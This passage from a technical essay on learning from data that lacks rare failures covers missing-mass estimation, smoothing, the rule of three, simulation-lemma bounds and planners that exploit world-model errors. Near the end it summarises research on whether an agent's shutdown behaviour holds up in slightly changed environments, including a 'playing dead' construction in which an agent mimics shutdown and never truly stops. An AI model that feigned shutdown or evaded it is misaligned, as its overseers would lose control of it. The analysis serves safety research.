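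A test on 16,043 intensive-care stays was less informative. The decision was whether to give a drug that raises blood pressure, and the reward was adequate blood pressure an hour later. All four methods estimated the new policy's value at 0.953 or 0.954. The true value is unknown. Nearly all patients reached that target, which also makes it hard to tell from these data which method was best.

Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, use data from other places instead of earlier times. If one hospital never used a treatment, similar hospitals may have. Their estimator, COPE, groups similar hospitals and puts the group's combined propensity in the denominator of each weight. Support then requires only that some hospital in the group tried the treatment on the same kind of patient. The estimate is unbiased if a reward model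 correctly accounts for the differences between hospitals. Natsubori and colleagues don't expect this to hold exactly in practice, and they give a formula for the bias when it fails.

They tested COPE on records from a video app in which almost every one of 1,411 users had watched almost every video, so the reward of nearly any recommendation was known. They created ten artificial domains with 100 records each and varied the share of actions that were new to the target domain, up to 80 percent. COPE had the lowest error throughout, and the new actions hardly affected it. With only one record per action in the target domain, the best competing method's mean squared error was 6.8 times COPE's.

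The artificial domains had different mixes of users and different logging policies, but a given user responded to a given video the same way in every domain. The differences in reward that the model has to get right were therefore zero, which made the task much easier than comparing real hospitals. If every hospital in the group has avoided an action, its effects remain as unknown as before.

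## Fitting a model to data in which the catastrophe has not yet happened

A log may lack an action because the old policy never took it, or lack an outcome because the outcome is rare. If an engineer fits a model of the plant to a log that contains no catastrophe, the standard fitting method gives the catastrophe a probability of exactly zero.

### How maximum likelihood produces a zero

Maximum likelihood chooses the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. Suppose a record covers n days, k of them with a catastrophe, and the model has one unknown, the daily probability p of a catastrophe. The probability of the record is

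pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is largest at p = k/n, the observed frequency. If k = 0, the expression becomes (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls as p rises, so the best fit is p = 0.

With a true rate of 0.001 per day, a 1,000-day record has no catastrophe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) uses this two-outcome model to show a problem with averaging the KL divergence D(P‖Q) over all the records that the true process might have produced. The divergence is infinite for 37 percent of those records, so the average is infinite too. The average stays infinite for longer records, even at 100,000 days, when the chance of no catastrophe is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Expected KL therefore can't distinguish a record length that misses the catastrophe more than a third of the time from one that practically never does.

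Neural networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. The training objective penalises a zero only on sequences in the training data, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so a lookup table could put all its probability on the training texts. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes its probabilities with a continuous function, so it also gives some probability to texts similar to those it was trained on. The probability it gives a particular unseen disaster depends on the network and on what the disaster resembles. If that probability is one in a billion, reweighting is barely easier than if it were zero.

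### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that stays finite. They want to predict how well a language model will do at Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The model needs to give good answers enough probability to produce one within N attempts. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N(P‖Q) = the probability, under P, that P(x)/Q(x) is at least N.

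Here P is the distribution of answers in the training data and Q is the model. Unlike KL, the coverage profile measures only how often the ratio P/Q reaches N, so a single infinite ratio can't make it infinite. Lower values are better.

For the plant, if the record contains no catastrophe, the ratio is infinite on the catastrophe and 0.999 on an ordinary day, so the coverage profile is 0.001 for every N from 2 upwards. If a 1,000-day record contains at least one catastrophe, the fitted probability is at least 0.001, so the ratio on the catastrophe is at most 1 and the profile is zero. The probability that a 1,000-day record contains no catastrophe is about 0.37, so the profile averaged over records is about 0.37 × 0.001, or 0.0004.

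Chen and colleagues extend this to any small rate p by considering two cases. If the number of observations n is at least roughly log(1/δ)/p, the observed frequency is at least half of p with probability 1 − δ, so the model understates the event by at most a factor of two. With fewer observations, the event may be missing from the data, but then p is at most about log(1/δ)/n. The coverage profile can't exceed p, so they obtain the bound by "simply writing off the missing mass". In both cases the profile is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/n.

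They also show that a small KL divergence guarantees good coverage:

Cov_N(P‖Q) ≤ D(P‖Q) / (log N − 1), for N greater than e.

If the plant model assigns the catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, D(P‖Q) is 0.013 nats. The bound at N = 1,000 is then about 0.002, twice the true value of 0.001. If the model assigns the catastrophe zero probability, the bound is infinite. The bound is also weak for long texts, because the divergence over a whole text generally grows with its length.

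Their main theorem shows that maximum likelihood can have good coverage even when KL is huge, provided the true distribution is one of the models the learner can choose. With high probability, the coverage profile is then at most a constant times the sum of two terms that shrink as the data grow. The first term depends on how many models the learner can choose from when even small differences between them count, and it also shrinks as N rises. The second counts only models that differ greatly, and it accounts for the missing mass. Neither depends explicitly on the length of the text or on the largest possible ratio.

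The proof rules out bad models because they fit the data poorly. If a model's ratio exceeds N on a noticeable share of outcomes, those outcomes will make up about the same share of the data. Each one lowers the model's log-likelihood by about log N compared with the truth, so a model with many of them can't be the best fit. But outcomes much rarer than one in n will probably not appear in the data, so the proof doesn't limit their ratios. Chen and colleagues prove that the missing-mass term can't be removed in general for maximum likelihood.

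### Graph experiments

Chen and colleagues tested coverage on small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs. Each graph had a start, a target and eight layers of four nodes between them. In six layers only one node led onward, and in the other two layers two nodes did, so there were four valid paths, but only one counted as correct. In 90 percent of the graphs, the correct path used odd-numbered nodes in odd layers and even-numbered nodes in even layers wherever there was a choice. In the other 10 percent, it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but using it was too difficult for the models to learn.

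During fine-tuning, KL fell steadily, but coverage improved only until the model did equally well on both kinds of graph. Coverage then got worse as further training lowered KL by favouring the common kind. For small N, KL and coverage predicted about equally well whether at least one of N answers would be correct, but for large N, coverage was the better predictor.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds apart and divides its probability between the two candidate paths:

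| Probability on the common and rare paths | KL divergence | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 nats | 82% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 50% | 99.9% |

The first model has the lower KL and is better with one attempt, but the second is better with ten.

Chen and colleagues suggest using a tournament to choose among saved versions of a model. Each version is compared with every other version by counting the held-out examples to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. The tournament selects the version whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this picked better versions than choosing the one with the lowest KL. It would not reveal a catastrophe that was missing from the held-out data, or one that every version excluded.

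A second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 16 to 24. Most graphs were easy, but 5 percent required choosing between two nodes in half of the layers, using a rule that the models could not learn. KL rose in proportion to the number of layers, while coverage stayed about the same. A model that guesses evenly on the hard graphs gives the correct path a probability of 1/16 with 8 layers and 1/4,096 with 24. The log ratio triples, but for N up to 16 the same 5 percent of graphs count as failures in the coverage profile at every depth. The coverage profile therefore suits someone who wants a high average score, but not someone who cares most about the hard 5 percent.

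### When the missing outcome carries the loss

Missing mass does little harm in best-of-N sampling because the reward for each prompt is either 0 or 1. If the model never produces the right answer to one prompt in a thousand, the average reward falls by at most 0.001. The model can also miss some good answers to a prompt without losing reward, as long as it finds another.

At the plant, ignoring the missing mass means ignoring the entire expected loss. Chen and colleagues' bound for the two-outcome model shrinks like 1/n, so for losses between 0 and R it allows an omitted expected loss on the order of R/n, which is small only when n is much larger than R. A guarantee that caps the ratio everywhere except on a small set of outcomes has the same weakness. The fitted model gives a planner that relies on it no reason to avoid the catastrophe.

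Reliability engineers face this problem too. Quigley and Revie (2011) emphasise that maximum likelihood gives unobserved failures a probability of zero and is therefore inadequate for risk-averse decisions. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues cite their work in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

### Add-one smoothing

The oldest repair comes from Laplace, who asked in the eighteenth century how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen so far. His method adds one imaginary observation to every possible outcome. As Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, describes, an outcome that never appeared in n observations then gets a probability of

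1/(n + k),

where k is the number of possible outcomes.

With 1,000 ordinary days and two possible outcomes, the catastrophe gets a probability of 1/1,002, close to the true rate of 0.001. The match is luck, because the record would look the same if the true rate were one in a million. If the engineer instead lists a million possible outcomes, the same data give the catastrophe a probability of about one in a million, and its expected loss falls from 998 to about 1. The ordinary day would also get a probability of only 0.001, so the model would assign a 99.9 percent chance to something entirely new happening each day.

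Adding a smaller number c to each count gives an unseen category a probability of c/(n + ck), which depends on both k and c. Painsky notes that these methods do poorly when k is large compared with n, and that k is often unknown. His example is a New Zealand report on 58 new cancer cases among Māori women and girls under 30. The report used 75 cancer types, 38 of which had no cases, but there are many more than 75 types of cancer.

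Smoothing keeps KL finite and stops a program from treating an unseen event as impossible. If engineers have a good reason for the number they add, such as accident rates at similar plants, the estimate can be sensible. Most of the information about the catastrophe then comes from those plants.

### The rule of three

Instead of estimating the rate, one can ask how high it could be without making a clean record surprising. If an event has probability θ on each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α and using log(1 − θ) ≈ −θ gives

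θ ≈ log(1/α)/n.

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and log(1/α) is about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n. After 1,000 days without a catastrophe, the limit is about 0.003 per day, and the expected loss could be as high as 3,000. The limit has the same form as the bound Chen and colleagues use to show that the missing mass is small enough to ignore. A safety engineer uses it to see how likely a catastrophe could still be, given the record.

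Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that observing no events doesn't prove a treatment harmless. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients, because the formula can't correct for events that nobody recorded.

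The true rate can be far below the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance also uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that appear only after a drug reaches the market. This can make some side effects look more common than they are. A side effect absent from a trial of 300 people would get a limit of one in 100, even if it affects one person in a million.

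Showing with 95 percent confidence that the daily rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million event-free days, or more than 8,000 years at one plant. Combining records from many plants can shorten the wait, but only if the plants are similar enough to have the same rate. The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant, so an event-free record from a new plant may be weak evidence about the rate once the plant's pipes have corroded.

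### Many possible catastrophes

The basic rule applies to a single event chosen in advance. A limit that holds for every unseen event at once has to account for the number of possible events, k, because a sample can easily miss one of many rare events. The simplest correction, which both Painsky and Colombi et al. use as a benchmark, replaces log(1/α)/n with log(k/α)/n.

Painsky derives a limit that doesn't grow with k when each observation has exactly one outcome. The probabilities must then sum to one, so at most 100 outcomes can have a probability of 0.01 or more, however long the list. For 1,000 observations and 95 percent confidence, his formula gives about 0.0078:

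| Possible outcomes | Add-one probability of an unseen outcome | Corrected rule of three | Painsky's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0037 | 0.0078 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0099 | 0.0078 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0168 | 0.0078 |

A longer list lowers the add-one probability of each unseen outcome but raises the corrected rule's limit. Raising the limit makes more sense for a cautious engineer, because a longer list contains more dangers that the record could have missed.

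Colombi and colleagues study events that can occur together, such as several parts of a plant failing on the same day, so the probabilities need not sum to one. When the number of possible events is known, they use the observed counts to tighten the simple correction. They also prove that no valid limit can generally be smaller than about log(K/α)/n, where K is the number of unseen events. If the number of possible events is unlimited, no useful limit can depend on n and α alone, so theirs also uses the observed counts and assumes that the probabilities have a finite sum.

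The Good–Turing estimator instead estimates the missing mass, the combined probability of all unseen outcomes, as the fraction of observations whose outcome appeared exactly once. If 20 kinds of fault each appeared once in 1,000 records, the estimate is 0.02. If all 1,000 records are ordinary days, no outcome appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, the same as under maximum likelihood.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator of the missing mass (the total probability of unseen outcomes) can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. They use outcomes that come in pairs, with each pair half as likely as the one before. Within a pair, one outcome has a quarter of the probability and the other has three quarters, in either order. Suppose a sample contains every outcome up to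 the first member of some pair and nothing beyond it. The missing mass is then either a quarter or three quarters of that pair's probability, plus the probability of all later pairs, which together are as likely as the whole pair. The same sample can therefore occur with two different values of the missing mass, in the ratio 5 to 7.

Ayed, Battiston and Camerlenghi (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, give a simpler proof of this impossibility. They also cite an earlier result that Good–Turing does work when the probabilities of rare outcomes fall off slowly, roughly as a power law. Applying that result to a plant requires assuming that the probabilities of its failures fall off this way. Even a perfect estimate of the total probability of unseen events would not show which events are missing or how much damage they would do.

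### Smoothing in robust optimisation

Some learning methods allow for the possibility that the data don't match the real world. Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, study one that chooses a decision with the smallest λ satisfying

expected loss under P ≤ τ + λ D(P‖Q), for every P that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

Here Q is the observed data, τ is an acceptable loss, and λ measures how quickly the guarantee weakens as the world departs from the data. If every recorded day was ordinary, the only distribution P that qualifies is Q itself. The method can then return λ = 0, the best possible value, without having tested any distribution that includes a catastrophe.

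Yan and colleagues apply Laplace smoothing to the data to get a guarantee for finite samples. With a chosen probability 1 − δ, the true expected loss stays below τ + λr, where r combines the expected KL divergence from the truth to the smoothed data with an allowance for sampling error. For two outcomes, 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.81. If the plant's engineers accept an average loss of τ = 2,000, and no available decision changes the size of the catastrophe, λ is about 790,000. The upper bound on expected loss is then about 640,000, while the true expected loss is 1,000 and the worst possible loss is 1,000,000.

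The guarantee improves with more data. With add-one smoothing and a fixed number of outcomes, the bias fades as real observations outnumber the imaginary ones that smoothing adds, although Yan and colleagues say that smoothing leaves a permanent bias. The method still requires someone to list the catastrophe as a possible outcome.

### When infinite KL is a false alarm

Infinite KL divergence can be harmless. When two classes of pictures have no inputs in common, as in the work of Aksoy and colleagues, it only means that the classes are perfectly distinguishable, which makes them easier to classify.

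The noise that Aksoy and colleagues add to make the KL divergence finite also determines how large it is. Suppose two classes each contain a single input, the two inputs are 1 apart, and each receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The KL divergence between the classes is then 1/(2σ²), which is 500,000 nats for σ = 0.001 and 500 billion for σ = 0.000001. Aksoy and colleagues also caution that the noise can invalidate a comparison they rely on. Processing data can't increase the KL divergence between classes, so the divergence in a network's output should not exceed the divergence in its input. This is guaranteed only if the network receives the same noisy inputs used to measure the input divergence.

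PAC-Bayes bounds can also give a false alarm. They limit how much worse a learned rule does on new data than on its training data, and they include the KL divergence from the learner's output, given the data, to a prior chosen beforehand. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) considers a learner that estimates the centre of a bell curve by averaging n numbers. Given a dataset, the learner puts all its probability on one value. No prior can give positive probability to every value the average might take, so the bound is infinite for every prior. Yet the average is an excellent estimate, and a slightly different value would have almost the same loss.

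Frey and colleagues get a finite bound without changing the learner. They divide the data into blocks and consider the distribution of the average when only one block is known. The unknown data spread this distribution over a range of values, so its divergence from a suitable prior is finite. For 1,000 observations in blocks of one, the bound on the expected gap between loss on the training data and loss on new data is about 0.011, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation uses a prior centred on the true mean, which the learner doesn't know.

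This bound limits the average gap over possible datasets. Frey and colleagues prove that it can't generally be turned into an equally strong bound for individual datasets. In their counterexample, the learner usually finds a rule with no error, but it overfits badly on a small fraction of datasets. The average gap is small because those datasets are rare.

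## Planning with a world model that leaves out a failure

World models are often used for planning. A program simulates many courses of action in the model and picks the one with the lowest predicted loss. If the model was learned from data without catastrophes, the simulations contain none either. Small errors can add up over the many steps of a plan, and the program can pick exactly those actions for which the model is wrong.

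### The simulation lemma

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and the policy picks an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step can also bring a loss. A world model replaces the true transition probabilities with learned ones.

The simulation lemma limits the gap between a policy's expected loss in the model and its expected loss in reality. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh on exploration. To derive it for a run of H steps, suppose that for every state and action, the true and predicted probabilities of the next state differ by at most e in total variation, and that the total loss of a run lies between 0 and L.

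Now imagine running the real system and the model side by side, with the same policy and the same starting state. While both are in the same state, they can take the same action. Their next-state distributions then overlap by at least 1 − e, so we can pair the random draws in such a way that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. After H steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − e)ᴴ. Runs that never separate have equal losses, and runs that do separate differ by at most L, so

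|true expected loss − predicted expected loss| ≤ L · (1 − (1 − e)ᴴ) ≤ H · e · L.

The argument ends by adding up the chances of separating at each step. It never divides by a probability, so it still works if the model gives zero probability to an outcome that can really happen.

Lobel and Parr track the overlap in a similar way. They show that the error in the older proofs keeps growing after the two distributions stop overlapping, which matters most for long horizons. In the version they study, losses are discounted by a factor γ per step. If each step's loss lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total can't exceed 100. For a total variation of 0.05, the original lemma allows an error of 495, which is vacuous. Lobel and Parr's bound allows 83, and they construct a pair of processes that reaches it exactly.

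### A failure with a chance of 1 in 100,000

Suppose the plant fails with probability 1 in 100,000 at each step. A run lasts 1,000 steps unless a failure ends it. The penalty is 1,000,000 for a failure and zero for everything else. The model gives failure a probability of zero and is otherwise perfect, so e is 0.00001.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected loss predicted by the model | 0 |
| True expected loss, 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰) | about 9,950 |
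| Largest error allowed by the overlap bound | about 9,950 |
| Largest error allowed by the simulation lemma, H · e · L | 10,000 |
| Largest error allowed by Pinsker's inequality with D(truth‖model) | infinite |
| Largest error allowed by Pinsker's inequality with D(model‖truth), 0.01 nats | about 71,000 |

A zero therefore breaks only some guarantees. Bounds that use importance weights or the KL divergence from truth to model become infinite, but the total-variation bound is almost exact. An engineer can add 10,000 to the model's predicted loss to get a safe upper limit on the actual loss.

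The bound is useful only if the loss has a known ceiling and H · e is well below 1. Over 100,000 steps, the lemma bounds the error at 1,000,000, the worst possible loss, while the true expected loss is about 632,000.

It also needs a value for e. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can compute this kind of distance from recorded transitions, because each record shows one outcome and not the probabilities behind it. They therefore bound the distance by quantities that can be estimated. One is the KL divergence from truth to model, which maximum likelihood minimises, but it is infinite here. Another, for models that predict a single next state, is the share of wrong predictions. This share is an upper bound on the average total variation, and it stays finite when the model excludes an outcome that can happen.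 In a record without failures, however, the share of missed failures is zero. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 failure-free steps to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

### When the planner chooses where the model is wrong

The derivation assumed an error of at most e for every state and action. Weaker versions of the lemma need only a small average error over the states and actions that the policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over those visited in the learned model, while *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) averages over those visited in the real system. A model's training error is an average over the training data, and nothing makes the planner choose actions like those in the data.

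Suppose one action makes up 0.1 percent of the training data and causes a crash 10 percent of the time. The model omits the crash but is otherwise correct. Its average total-variation error on the data is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, so it looks excellent. If a planner always takes this action, the model's error is 0.1 at every step, and each use has a 10 percent chance of causing a crash. After ten uses, the chance of at least one crash is 65 percent.

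A ratio links the two errors:

error where the planner goes ≤ (largest ratio of planner frequency to data frequency) × error on the data.

The planner always takes the action, but the action appears in the data only one time in 1,000, so the ratio is 1,000. Multiplying this by the error on the data, 0.0001, gives the 0.1. If the action never appears in the data, the error on the data is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the bound places no limit on the planner's error.

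This case has two support mismatches. One is that the model gives the crash zero probability, which total variation can handle because it stays finite. The other is that the action has zero probability in the data, and this brings back a ratio that the simulation lemma had seemed to avoid. In Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for planning from a fixed dataset, this ratio multiplies the model's error. They say that it can be "arbitrarily large" when the planned policy reaches states that the data-gathering policy never visits, and that the planned policy can then be arbitrarily worse than the old one.

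Replacing the model's zero with a tiny number helps very little. If the model gives the crash a probability of one in a billion, the average KL divergence on the training data is only about 0.0017 nats. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the average total variation by 0.03. Multiplying by 1,000 gives a bound of 30, which is vacuous because total variation can't exceed 1.

Planners are also likely to find such actions. Ross and Bagnell explain that a model can badly underestimate costs where it had few data, and that optimisation then favours those regions because their predicted costs are low. If the risky action saves 1 per use and a crash costs 1,000,000, the model predicts a saving of 1 each time, but the true average result is a loss of about 100,000.

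A planner is safe from this if the error is small for every state and action. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the model is then worse than the true best policy by at most twice the bound on the error in a policy's value. The bound is doubled because the model's estimate may be too high for the first policy and too low for the second, each by the full bound. If e is 0.00001 everywhere, the plant's planner can lose at most about 19,900 compared with the best policy.

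### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

Researchers call this problem model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the true system ranks them the other way round. For processes with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that every model is exploitable if the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or all policies are equally good in either the model or the true system. The result still holds if the planner considers only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

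The proof compares the small changes to a policy that improve its value in the model with those that improve it in reality. If some change helps in the model and hurts in reality, a small step in that direction gives two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no policy has such a change, the two rankings must agree completely.

This theorem doesn't measure the size of a reversal, and many reversals will be trivial. The paper therefore also defines a tolerance ε and examines when a policy that beats another by more than ε in the model can never lose to it by more than ε in reality. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a simple sufficient condition is that the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is below √(ε/δ), where δ is the largest total variation over all states and actions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the exact formula allows a horizon of about 317 steps. If the model omits a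 10 percent chance of a crash, δ is at least 0.1 and the horizon falls to at most about four steps. This guarantee contains no probability ratio, but it depends on the worst error anywhere, including for actions that nobody has tried.

Experiments show the problem in current systems. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), the predicted cost of a plan keeps falling as the planner searches, but the true cost stops falling or rises. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimised action sequences push a model into situations that were rare or absent in training, where small errors accumulate. Starting the search near the training data is one way to limit this. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) proves a bound on the model's error for the planner's first candidates, including a penalty that grows with the mismatch between those candidates and the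 training data. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner refines its search, which is when exploiting the model's errors becomes a problem.

### Putting failures into the data

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm that plans with the current model, runs the resulting policy in the real system, adds the new transitions to the dataset and fits the model again. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution. The guarantee no longer includes the ratio for the planned policy, but it still includes the ratio for whatever policy one wants to match, so the exploration data should cover what a good policy would do.

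They tested this on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly circles with its nose pointing inwards. For every choice of exploration data, the algorithm did better than fitting a model to one fixed kind of data. In each of the two hovering tests, the fixed approach did well with only one of the three choices.

In the crash example, the planner uses the action all the time, so it would soon reach the 29 uses needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a crash. Exploitation exposes this kind of error quickly, but only through crashes, which do little harm in a simulator and may be unacceptable in a plant. If the failure had a chance of 1 in 100,000 per step, the planner would still need about 300,000 steps for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

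Other methods keep the planner close to the data by penalising actions the model is uncertain about. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, argues that this prevents the planner from improving beyond what the data cover. It proposes instead to stage offline the failures a planner would explore, have an expert annotate them, and refit the model on the states the planner reaches.

Robot world models also need failures in their data because a model trained mostly on successes may predict success for actions that fail. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of such models, an attempt to lift a milk carton fails in reality, but the model generates a video of a clean lift. The paper attributes this to training mostly on successes. Xu, Hu and colleagues found the same tendency in four released robot models in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026). In one set of simulated tasks, a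 model with extra training on the official data rated 80 percent of 484 action sequences known to fail as likely successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average rating was only 0.003 higher for successful sequences than for failed ones.

Xu and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and ran each altered version to see whether it failed. Training on the results cut the share of failures rated as likely successes to 30 percent and widened the gap between the average ratings to 0.28. False alarms also increased, from 31 to 38 percent of successful sequences. On a physical robot arm, a model trained further on successes alone predicted success-like results for 27 of 30 failures. Two models trained with the altered demonstrations did so for 10 and 12 of the 30.

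A model can also seem cautious because it predicts failure almost every time. In another group of tasks, the models rated only 2.5 percent of failures as likely successes, but they also rated 99 percent of successes as failures. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a model can distinguish successes from failures.

With equal numbers of failures, the altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124, while fresh failures from the robot's own policy produced one of only 0.014. This suggests that running the current policy, as Ross and Bagnell do, is not always the most efficient way to learn about failure. An altered demonstration shows what a different action does from the same starting point, which an ordinary failed attempt does not. But the main simulated tests used the same kinds of alteration as the training, so they provide little evidence about failures that nobody thought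 to stage.

### Will an agent still shut down in a slightly different environment?

An agent's shutdown behavior, like its expected loss, can differ between a model and reality. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an AI agent that shuts down in the environment where people tested it will also do so in a similar one. They represent shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave. They study shutdown because an agent that seeks power, by nearly any definition, has a reason to keep running.

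Their first result concerns near-optimal policies and needs a way to measure how similar two environments are. They use a bisimulation metric. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does. This is all or nothing, and *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) notes that slight numerical changes can completely alter which states count as equivalent. A metric replaces the yes or no with a distance:

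d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions, of c_R · |difference in reward| + c_T · W(next states from s, next states from t).

Here c_R and c_T are positive weights that add to 1, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions. W uses d itself as the distance between states, so the definition is recursive, and later steps count for less. To compare two environments, Gunter and colleagues match each state in either one with the closest state in the other and take the largest of these distances.

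The metric contains no ratio of probabilities, so support mismatch can't make it infinite. Suppose one state repeats forever and another is identical except for a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing at each step. With c_T = 0.9 and distances of at most 1, the distance between the two states is less than 0.0001.

The theorem applies to an environment in which every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. There is then a positive δ such that, in any environment less than δ away from the first, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. The result requires that no other state in the new environment lie within √δ of a shutdown state.

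Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that this may cover very little. The permitted change δ may be extremely small, and the time to compute the distance grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states. An agent can also resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe. Adding a 1 in N chance of shutdown at every step, whatever the agent does, is enough to make an environment safe by their definition.

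### Playing dead

Without the condition on nearby states, the theorem is false. Gunter and colleagues prove this by adding a "playing dead" state that closely resembles shutdown. Every transition that led to shutdown now leads to the playing-dead state instead. One action in that state earns a tiny reward δ and has a probability δ of taking the agent back to a valuable part of the environment. Otherwise the agent stays in the playing-dead state.

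With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, the distance between playing dead and shutdown is below 0.01. An agent that keeps choosing the escape action stays inactive for 1,000 steps on average and then returns to work. Making δ smaller brings the two environments arbitrarily close, but near-optimal policies in the new environment never reach shutdown.

The construction is somewhat extreme because it removes every route to shutdown, so no policy could shut down there. But it does show what the metric ignores. A small bisimulation distance guarantees that the best achievable reward changes little, as is the case here. The metric also discounts what happens after 1,000 steps, whereas safety is defined by whether the agent ever shuts down.

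The change gives probability zero to a transition to shutdown that used to have positive probability, so the KL divergence from the old transition probabilities to the new ones is infinite. If an action used to lead to shutdown with certainty, the total variation for that action is now 1. The simulation lemma's bound would be too loose to be useful for this environment, but it would not give false reassurance. The bisimulation distance stays small because it places the false shutdown close to the real one.

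### Transitions that must not disappear

The second positive result concerns a fixed policy and is meant to cover language models. Each state has a position given by a list of numbers, such as the internal representation a language model computes for its input, and similar inputs have nearby positions. The policy's action probabilities must change smoothly with position, at a limited rate. Safety is now defined as the probability of eventually reaching shutdown, so a small chance of failure is acceptable.

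Gunter and colleagues prove that a small enough change to the environment can't make this probability drop suddenly, although it can make it jump up. The size of a change combines how far the states move with the sum of all changes in transition probabilities. For small changes, the drop in safety is at most

k · (1 + k) · (number of shutdown states) · (size of the change), with k = 1/(1 − λ).

λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for states that can still reach shutdown. If there is only one such state, λ is the probability of staying in it for another step. With one shutdown state and λ = 0.9, a change of size 0.0001 can lower the probability of shutdown by at most 0.011. With λ = 0.99, the formula gives a bound of 1.01, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

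A "small enough" change must also preserve support, meaning that no possible transition becomes impossible. Suppose an agent can shut down only through a transition that has probability one in a million at each step. It will eventually shut down with probability 1. Setting that transition's probability to zero changes the probabilities by only two millionths in total, but the agent then never shuts down. With finitely many states, there is always a smallest positive transition probability, and changes smaller than that can't make a possible transition impossible. The range of changes the theorem allows therefore shrinks as the rarest necessary transition becomes rarer.

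In a footnote, Gunter and colleagues remark that this condition suggests comparing environments by KL divergence. An infinite value would be a useful warning that a route to shutdown may have disappeared. A small finite value is less informative. If the probability of the one-in-a-million transition falls to one in a trillion, the KL divergence per step from the old environment to the new one is only about 0.000013 nats. Eventual shutdown still has probability 1, but the average wait rises from a million steps to a trillion.

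Earlier work on verifying computer systems used the same condition. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) studies games whose outcome depends on what happens in the long run. If two games have the same supports, the difference between their values goes to zero as their transition probabilities converge. The paper gives examples with unequal supports in which the values still differ by 1 as the probabilities converge. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), on planning with uncertain transition probabilities, also assumes constant support in its proofs that long-run values change continuously.

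### Newer results on behavioural distances

In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study when a behavioural distance is reliable if the probabilities are only estimates. They consider systems without actions, in which each state has a visible label. Their distance between two states is the lowest probability, over all ways of pairing runs from those states, that the paired runs ever show different labels. Unlike the metric of Gunter and colleagues, it doesn't discount later steps.

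Suppose two states have the same label and each repeats forever. The distance between them is 0. If one of them instead has a small probability e of moving to a state with a different label at each step, the probability that it moves within H steps is 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, which approaches 1 as H grows. The distance over an unlimited run therefore jumps from 0 to 1 for any positive e. This is the limiting case of the simulation lemma's weakness at long horizons. An engineer who merged the two states because they looked identical in a fitted model could be completely wrong about the long run.

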